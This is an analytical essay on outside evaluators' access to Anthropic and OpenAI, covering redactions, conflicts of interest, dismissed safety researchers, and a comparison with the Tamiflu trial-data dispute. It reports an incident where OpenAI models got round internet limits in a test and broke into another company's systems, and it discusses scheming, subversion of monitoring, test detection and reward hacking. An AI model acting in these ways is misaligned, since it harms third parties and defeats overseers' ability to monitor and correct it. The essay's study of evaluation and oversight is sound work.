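METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the confidential details it removed could help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because the assessment was about AI speeding up AI research, and a detailed account of how one company does this might help others do the same, increasing the risk METR was studying. It is also a convenient reason for a company that wants to protect trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell from the published report how many deletions served each purpose.

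Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. For now, METR is the only independent body known to have examined the evidence for this assessment, and it cannot share that evidence. A second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality could check METR's reading without making anything public, though it would also need Anthropic's consent.

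Anthropic had more power over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, including a veto, than over the November assessment. Yet it removed nothing from the review and most of the best evidence from the assessment. This is probably because the earlier review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had extensive non-public data. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for its conclusions, but it also gives the company more to redact. How much the public learns therefore doesn't depend only on whether the company has a veto.

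### A disagreement about the factor of two

On the same day, METR published a second report, in which it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's August risk report. In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

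Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but it didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was about it.

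Anthropic had an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A warning threshold is meant to make a company prepare before the danger is large, so a company can be right about the present danger and still be late in noticing that its models have crossed the threshold.

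This is the best evidence so far that the terms work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review as well, and METR still published a disagreement that was based on a private document. METR says its report describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

METR didn't obviously need company laptops or a desk in the office to make this finding, though. The finding came largely from comparing two versions of one report, and METR had received both versions of a risk report as early as 2025. A right to read the private version of every risk report would be much easier to grant than employee-level access, and easier to write into a contract. It wouldn't replace the other kinds of access, since a company could leave something out of both versions.

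### Too small and too close?

Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, answered the title question of that September article with a flat "No". The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but most of its objections do not depend on them.

Gyges considers METR's lack of independence the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

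Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof.

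METR guards against financial conflicts of interest better than social ones. It refuses money from the developers and cannot take donations from their employees. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With this range of donors, it can probably survive the loss of any one of them. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers take social ties into account but does not remove them.

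Gyges objects that the free tokens METR receives are worth cash, and METR acknowledges using a significant quantity of them for evaluations, research and engineering. Even if the tokens don't affect anyone's judgement, they give a developer another way to put pressure on METR. The developer could stop supplying them without changing the formal agreement, making METR's work slower or more expensive.

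Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and says that METR could not even record what the company is doing, let alone check it. This objection is partly right, because it holds for continuous supervision. But METR reached a useful, if uncertain, answer to one well-defined question in eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Amodei's proposal would strain METR more, because it asks every frontier company to take in a team. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so placing six people at each of four companies would use nearly all of them.

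Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Gyges calls this the least of the objections, but it matters most for lasting access. METR's staff know, Gyges writes, that "if they don't play nice they can simply be kicked out". A company can opt out of this arrangement, unlike oversight that the law requires. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

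The absence of a veto protects the report METR is writing now, but it doesn't guarantee METR access to write the next one. An evaluator that wants to return has a reason to be tactful even when nobody can censor its reports.

METR's record gives some reassurance. It criticised Anthropic's February report and then received deeper access, and in November it criticised the August report as well. A month later White told the Commons committee that METR's findings were "serious". However, these disagreements were fairly comfortable for Anthropic, since METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low and Amodei had already been warning about acceleration. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would force Anthropic to delay a profitable model, or embarrass it ahead of a share sale or in court. Outsiders also can't tell whether METR has softened any of its criticism.

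### Letting readers judge the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, proposes a different way to keep evaluators honest. Outside investigators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra's reason is that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about the risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

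Cotra expects this to help in several ways. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make it hard to share details with a competitor in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate over standards. Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying outright, but they would no longer have to rely on its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

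This is a good answer to Gyges's complaint about closeness, because an evaluator's friendships matter less if anyone can inspect the evidence. Cotra thinks METR came near this standard in its August report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as METR could.

The November assessment falls well short of the same standard. Cotra had accepted that redactions to protect intellectual property would make perfect transparency impossible, but in this case they covered most of the best evidence. Readers must rely on METR's judgement, so its social ties to the industry matter again. Gyges and Cotra disagree about METR's worth, but such a broad right to redact is a problem on either view, because neither METR nor its critics can show whether its judgement was biased.

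Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If access ends, another evaluator can still rerun a published test on a later model, even through an ordinary account, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an interview with one of its researchers or a search through its internal data.

### Who could end METR's access, and what it would keep

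Anthropic could refuse to renew METR's access, or end it early for any reason or none unless the contract limits its reasons. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company could cite incidents like these to end access, either as a pretext or out of honest concern. The US government could also restrict access with a directive like the one in June, which would shut out any METR evaluator who was not an American.

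Anthropic could end METR's access within minutes by disabling the team's accounts, because the team works on Anthropic's equipment and through its systems. METR's estimate for October would still stand, but METR would need to return to learn whether the pace of research had changed since then.

If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would keep its published reports and whatever unredacted information its staff remembered, though confidentiality would prevent them from using that information in public. The internal data would stay with Anthropic. Other companies and journalists would probably notice, because Amodei had promised this access in public and urged competitors to copy it. Dropping METR soon afterwards would damage his case for a slowdown that others could verify. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to continue the access while Amodei is making that case. METR would be less protected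 under a later chief executive, or if Anthropic decided to keep Accenture and SecureBio and let METR's agreement lapse.

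## Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei's example and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Shortly before, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had got round limits on internet access during an internal test and broken into another company's live systems. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Employee-like access would at least have let them query the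 model and examine the data directly.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the first evaluators in the new programme as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access that outsiders have not generally had but is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access", meaning that Apollo may look only at what its assignment covers.

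OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reads this as a retreat from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong. He still welcomes the pilots, since the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. The difference between the two promises matters because almost any contract with an evaluator would satisfy the Accord. The pledge's term "employee-like" is also vague, but outsiders can at least compare an evaluator's access with an employee's.

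### Why Apollo wanted to work inside

Apollo had made its case for embedding in September. Outside evaluators have often tested the final checkpoint, the version of a model from the end of training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too little. First, companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alarms. Third, models can increasingly detect when somebody is testing them.

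The first two reasons are strong. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so even a perfect test of the finished model would have missed it, and querying a model can't show whether anyone was watching it in March. The third reason is weaker by itself, because a model can recognise a test inside the company as easily as outside. Embedding helps mainly because evaluators can study records of the model's ordinary work, when it was not being tested.

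Apollo then set out what it would check. Its subject is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and in particular subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods for aligning or controlling it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

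1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. The model never attempted it while staff were using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The four claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence of safety if the monitors could not have noticed attempted misbehaviour, and good behaviour on tests is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for hiding things. An evaluator who can examine only one of the claims can therefore say very little about whether the model is safe to use.

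### What the four evaluators agreed to do

| Evaluator | Time and staff | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | The four claims about subversion, in two stages | Two reports, subject to redactions and a rule about what employees say |
| Goodfire | Unclear | The internals of models during training, to help monitor and debug them | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
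| METR | Unclear | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; later, OpenAI's monitors | Unclear |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; number of staff unclear | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

For the first stage, OpenAI was to give Apollo selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data and test results, and records of what the company's monitors had flagged. OpenAI also promised Apollo access to researchers who could explain the context, and computing power to run its own experiments.

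METR's first assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The choice of run is sensible because new misbehaviour is most likely to appear in the largest one. But in the wording Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI only "intends" to conduct the two assessments, and its agreement to the one on monitoring is preliminary.

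Goodfire's role has the least to do with outside oversight. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Refusing an offer of that size is some evidence of independence, but a company that may receive another offer has an interest in pleasing the bidder. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from telling the public how safe they are.

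Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. METR's general policy is to refuse developers' money. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire.

### How Transluce's agreement works

Transluce has described its terms of access in unusual detail. Its team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can also study selected internal tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

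OpenAI must approve each team member beforehand and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are fair, but they leave OpenAI room for discretion. For example, it could most easily exclude a former employee, who might know best where to look.

Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommend instead that the developer grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator that reason. Transluce does have the right to disclose the limits of its access. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

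Suppose Transluce finds that a model behaves well on the deception tests OpenAI selected, and asks to see the tests OpenAI left out. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can report the refusal and say that it therefore cannot tell whether the tests it saw are representative. The right to report this doesn't give Transluce the missing tests, but it makes each refusal a little embarrassing for OpenAI and lets readers judge how much weight to give the favourable result.

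Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a category about as broad as the one in METR's agreement with Anthropic. Transluce describes these as requests, but it also says it may disclose whether "OpenAI's restrictions" affected its conclusions, so OpenAI probably makes the final decision on redactions.

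The second restriction, which is more unusual, is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo argues that findings of this kind matter most, because an internal model can cause harm long before release. But if the unreleased model deceives its users far more often than the released ones, Transluce can't say so publicly. The rule is understandable, because competitors could learn from the results what an unreleased model can do. Still, OpenAI could have protected much of that secrecy while letting the public learn more, either by delaying publication until release or by letting Transluce publish the safety findings without the capability scores.

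Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will at least reach people outside OpenAI's management, because Transluce will give them to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that fails. This gives Transluce more recourse than it would have with only a contact at the company. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, and a dispute that goes through every level could easily take up much of a six-week pilot. Charnock and colleagues think that, as embedded assessment matures, serious concerns that the company's own bodies fail to resolve should go to a government body.

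Transluce will document all these conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Until they do, Transluce has a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI.

### What an employee can tell an evaluator

An attestation rule bars Apollo from publishing anything based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

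Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for ten days of a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this or look for the missing days in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and the records were outside Apollo's assignment, Apollo could not include the engineer's remark in its report. It could write, without mentioning the ten days, that OpenAI had declined to attest to information from a staff discussion and that Apollo therefore could not conclude that monitoring had covered the whole run.

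Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or out of date, and an evaluator who publishes a casual remark may mislead people. A statement that OpenAI has formally confirmed is also better evidence than an anonymous one, because the company would find it hard to disown later. But OpenAI decides which statements to confirm. Apollo's protection against this is being able to check for itself, so the rule does more harm when Apollo can see less.

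NPR reports that Apollo must also bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches the team without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That helps when the evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but it does little for a worried employee who doesn't want their manager to know about the conversation.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

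Employees had a recent reason to be careful. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

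OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was.

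The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says that "talking to METR" was his job, but that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR and gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

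Outsiders can't settle this. Even an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator has no right to hand over everything, and Korbak's account of his own dismissal doesn't show that the other two cases also concerned METR. But a company that says staff broke clear policies could describe those policies without revealing secrets. OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it had not turned against METR itself.

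The larger effect is probably on the people who stayed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In their view, conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal, so "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." The three have an interest in this account, but the worry is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because nobody outside the investigation knows what they did wrong.

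Evaluators depend on such people because they can explain what a company's documents may leave out, such as that a test was run badly or that a dashboard omits half the traffic. If staff stop volunteering this information, an evaluator learns less even though its formal rights are unchanged. It may not notice the loss, and so may not disclose it as a limit.

The attestation rule could help here or make things worse. OpenAI's new protocols have a section on discussions with employees, and a clear rule that approved staff may answer an evaluator's questions would give them some of the certainty requested in the letter. But OpenAI would also learn from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. With six evaluators and a short list of approved employees, it may easily guess who. A promise not to punish staff for what they say to evaluators in good faith would deal with that, and would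 be easy for OpenAI to make if its account of the dismissals is correct.

### Apollo says its pilot became narrower

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). The November plan had covered several models and checkpoints in the first stage, and internal use and monitoring as well by the end. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

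It is unclear when the scope shrank, or whether OpenAI withdrew something it had clearly promised. Meinke's words also fit a disagreement about what the assignment had meant from the start. This ambiguity is a general weakness of scoped access. When an agreement offers "selected" models and "relevant" data, the developer can limit what the evaluator sees by reading those words strictly, and still sincerely say it has kept the agreement.

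The limits could severely restrict what Apollo can conclude. Apollo might be able to tell from one part of one model's training whether that part rewarded subversion, but it could not tell whether other parts did, whether the model had attempted subversion in internal use, or whether the monitors would have caught it. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group founded by Sydney Von Arx, also think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo still plans to publish reports and can describe the constraints in them.

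EconoTimes does not report a direct reply from OpenAI to Meinke. In November, the company gave NPR a general answer to complaints about access, saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said at the time that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Meinke's complaint is that evaluators get too little access, which could be true even if Ahmad is right about what they can see.

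### Is limited access reasonable?

OpenAI has some good reasons to start small. People who work in a company's offices come across secrets by accident, including ones unrelated to safety. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedding can put more intellectual property at risk than remote testing does, and that developers may fear legal and reputational damage if an evaluator finds something improper. Supervising visitors also takes time from the employees who know the systems best. A short pilot lets both sides find problems before committing to anything larger.

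Most of these arguments, though, justify supervision more than a narrow scope. An evaluator on site uses the company's devices under its physical security, which is safer than sending a sensitive model to somebody else's office. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated operations, limiting what they can take off site, vetting them, and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's protocols already include a secure environment and cooling-off periods, so it could show evaluators more.

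Von Arx criticizes the scopes as very narrow and says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI made a similar point in September, when it wrote that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". Assessors will find that hard if they can examine only what the company chooses. Full access to Slack seems excessive for a first pilot, since the messages would include personal and legal matters, but the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents would be a reasonable place to start.

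Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best evidence against OpenAI's caution, because Anthropic is a close competitor with similar secrets and evidently thought it could manage the danger. Anthropic's redactions limited what the public learned, but METR saw the evidence before forming its view. An evaluator that never sees the evidence can only report that it is missing, and may be unable to tell whether it matters.

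Timing is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter, and regard periodic reviews as a stopgap. Six weeks is very little by that standard, though it is longer than most outside tests of the past two years. If OpenAI does give Transluce broader access in early 2027, the claim that these were first steps will be much more credible. If the next round has the same limits or doesn't happen, Mowshowitz's reading of November as a retreat will be more convincing.

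### How the access could end

OpenAI can end or cut back any of the four arrangements. It decides on Transluce's requests for more access, and it can let any pilot finish without starting another. The US government could also interfere, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The evaluators' published terms list no grounds that OpenAI would need to end a pilot. Apollo's agreement does bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protects the wording of a report, but no comparable protection is known for Apollo's access while it gathers evidence.

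OpenAI could cut off Transluce's and Apollo's access within minutes, because both work inside its environment. The Safety and Security Committee might reverse the decision, but it has no public deadline to answer, and Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January regardless.

Afterwards, the evaluators would keep their published findings and their own test methods, which they could run again on released models. Only the committee would keep Transluce's results on internal-only models. Transluce and Apollo would both keep the right to explain what they could not see. Because Apollo has that right, outsiders learned of its complaint with most of the four months left, which gives OpenAI time to widen the assignment before the final report.

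## The Tamiflu trials: four years to obtain promised data

Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much access OpenAI promised. Medical researchers had a similar dispute with the Swiss drug company Roche over trials of its influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). The researchers belonged to the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports of its trials, but it took until September 2013 to deliver them.

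By then governments had spent heavily on the drug. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 influenza pandemic, and Britain spent £424 million, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. American health officials expected Tamiflu to keep people out of hospital and save lives.

### What a clinical study report contains

A clinical study report is a company's full account of one drug trial, written for regulators. It has the same main parts as a journal article but adds the trial's protocol, the analysis plan and many tables, and it can run to thousands of pages. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) explains that regulators read this document rather than the journal article when they decide whether to approve a drug.

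Journal articles leave out much of what someone checking a trial needs. Germany's drug assessment institute looked for 12 basic items, such as how a trial assigned patients to groups and what side effects they had. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items and journal publications on 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. The institute had publications for nearly twice as many trials as it had reports for, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is very large.

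The published article on one Tamiflu trial reported no serious adverse events related to the drug. The study report listed ten serious events, and the trial's doctors had marked three of them, in two patients, as possibly related to Tamiflu. In answers printed in *Roche responds* (Cohen, 2012), Roche said that one patient had become pregnant, which it routinely records, and that the other had a bowel infection, which it blamed on an antibiotic. Roche may well be right, but a reader of the article would not have known that the trial's doctors had considered a link to the drug possible.

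Reviewers who rely on articles also miss unpublished trials. By October 2012 the Cochrane team knew of at least 123 trials of Tamiflu. About 60% of the patient data from Roche's completed late-stage treatment trials was still unpublished, according to Godlee's (2012) *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*.

### Eight unpublished trials

In 2006 Tom Jefferson, who led the Cochrane review, concluded from published papers that drugs like Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions. The British health service's research institute commissioned an update in 2009. Doshi (2009) recalls in *Neuraminidase inhibitors* that Jefferson wrote to the team that he expected "no new effectiveness data". Two days after Jefferson's message, a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, sent Cochrane a comment that changed the project.

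Hayashi pointed out that the claim about complications came from a 2003 analysis of ten Roche trials. Roche employees had co-written the analysis, and eight of the trials had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Tug of war for antiviral drugs data* (Belluz, 2014) reports that Jefferson's team had not known these unpublished trials existed.

Regulators who had seen the trials disagreed about them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided they did not show a reduction in complications and cited Roche for claiming otherwise. Roche says the FDA wanted evidence such as chest X-rays to confirm pneumonia, which the trials had not collected, while European regulators accepted a doctor's diagnosis. Outsiders could not judge who was right without knowing how each trial had defined and recorded complications.

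### A promise and 3,200 pages

Roche first declined to share the data in October 2009 because another group was starting a similar analysis. It then offered a confidentiality agreement that, according to Doshi and colleagues, would have required the reviewers to keep all the data secret and barred them from revealing the agreement's "existence and terms". The reviewers refused to sign. The published terms for METR and Transluce are much better on this point, because both evaluators can say that an agreement exists and that it kept evidence from the public.

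The BMJ, a British medical journal, published the updated review on 8 December 2009 without the eight trials. The reviewers could no longer say whether Tamiflu prevented serious complications. Roche replied the same day that full reports would "shortly be available" to genuine researchers through a password-protected site (Smith, 2009). In another statement that day, the company gave the timing as "within the coming days".

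Smith also complained that the team had pursued its questions through Channel 4 News when it could have asked Roche for the data under a standard agreement, and that Jefferson had been a paid consultant to Roche from 1997 to 1999. The consultancy was fair to mention, though it hardly suggests a bias against the company.

Roche then supplied about 3,200 pages of partial reports on the ten trials. The reviewers did not notice at first that the reports were incomplete, and Roche later cited their apparent satisfaction as a reason to send nothing more. A single full report can exceed 8,000 pages, according to the Cochrane team. The missing parts included the trial protocols and the history of changes to them, which a reviewer needs to check whether a company altered its plans.

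Over the next year Roche kept changing its reasons for withholding data. In August 2010 it questioned whether some of the reviewers were independent enough and objected that they had copied journalists into emails. In January 2011 it said the reviewers had all the data they required. In April it told them that it would not supply any more detail and that assessing medicines was regulators' job. Jefferson eventually counted at least 12 reasons.

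Meanwhile Roche gave data to two Harvard professors, Marc Lipsitch and Miguel Hernán, who had signed an agreement. They confirmed the 2003 finding and concluded that the drug reduced lower respiratory complications that needed antibiotics. Their conclusion may be correct, but Roche was choosing who could check its evidence, which made even an honest confirmation less persuasive.

### The European regulator's copies

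In 2011 the reviewers instead made a freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves drugs for the European Union, and received tens of thousands of pages. They used these and other regulators' documents in a new review, published in January 2012. The review found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 21 hours. It also raised concerns about side effects missing from the published papers. Cohen writes that without the regulators' documents, the dispute might have ended in stalemate.

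Roche had said that patient confidentiality and intellectual property limited what it could release. The EMA's copies also let the reviewers test this claim. The EMA had removed very little from them, and the reviewers found no commercially sensitive information in what remained.

However, the EMA lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that the agency refused to request the missing material from Roche and that the reviewers complained to the EU Ombudsman. The missing reports weakened Roche's argument that regulators had already checked the data. Roche said it had made full data "available" to health authorities, but that did not mean they had examined it.

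### From a public campaign to full release

In October 2012 the BMJ started a campaign to make Roche keep its promise. It published the reviewers' correspondence with Roche, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its editor, Fiona Godlee, wrote an open letter to John Bell, a British scientist on Roche's board. She included a table of the report sections Roche was still refusing to release, and told Bell that the directors were individually and collectively responsible for the company's behaviour. Bell passed the letter on to Roche.

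Roche was also under pressure from its regulator, the EMA, which had reportedly begun infringement proceedings against it (Medical Xpress, *BMJ editor urges Roche to fulfil promise to release Tamiflu trial data*, 2012). When Roche wrote to the reviewers in November about "our debate on Tamiflu data", they replied that there could be no debate until it released the reports (Medical Xpress, *Release all Tamiflu data as promised, argue researchers*, 2012).

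GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes the competing drug Relenza, announced a system for sharing trial data in 2012 and sent the reviewers five discs of Relenza reports early in 2013. Roche followed with a new pledge in March, apparently with conditions, according to Medical Xpress' *Cochrane group skeptical about latest Roche pledges* (2013). Cohen's *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* (2013) reports that on 2 April Roche offered reports on all 74 trials it had sponsored, to be released in stages after Roche had edited them. The reviewers had received six discs from Roche by September. Together the two companies sent more than 160,000 pages, and neither required a confidentiality agreement.

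### What the full reports showed

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) published the results in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They had obtained 107 study reports from Roche, GSK and the EMA. Their formal analysis covered 46 placebo-controlled trials: 20 of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants, and 26 of Relenza, with 14,628.

In adults with flu symptoms, Tamiflu cut the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, a difference of about 17 hours (95% confidence interval 8 to 25). The team found no significant effect on hospital admissions. For every 100 adults treated, there was one fewer case of pneumonia, but those diagnoses were unconfirmed. In the five trials where doctors recorded pneumonia on a more detailed form, the team found no significant benefit.

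Tamiflu caused nausea in one extra patient in every 28 and vomiting in one in every 22. When people took it to prevent influenza, it kept about one in 33 from falling ill. It also seemed to cause psychiatric problems in about one in 94, though the confidence interval ran from one in 36 to one in 1,538.

The full reports changed some conclusions far more than others. The estimated effect on symptoms was close to the 2012 estimate of 21 hours. But the evidence no longer supported the claim that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions, which Jefferson's 2006 review had accepted and which was a main reason for stockpiling the drug. The team also concluded that the trials could not settle whether Tamiflu reduced complications, because none of them had defined pneumonia.

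### A reanalysis that disagreed

A year later, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, published in The Lancet. They analysed individual patient records, which Roche gave them, from nine trials with 4,328 patients. LSHTM, the London university where Dobson worked, calls this the first analysis to use such records from all the trials.

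| Effect of Tamiflu in adults | Jefferson and colleagues | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main group analysed | Everyone in the trials | Patients with confirmed influenza |
| Symptoms | 17 hours shorter | 25 hours shorter |
| Hospital admissions | No significant effect | 0.6%, against 1.7% on placebo |
| Chest complications | Unsettled | 4.9% needed antibiotics, against 8.7% on placebo |
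| Extra patients who vomited | 4.6 in 100 | 4.7 in 100 |

Much of the difference comes from which patients each team counted. The trials enrolled people with flu-like symptoms and confirmed later which of them had influenza. Dobson's team focused on the infected patients, since an antiviral drug should help only them. When the team counted everyone enrolled, the benefit fell to about 18 hours, almost the same as Cochrane's figure.

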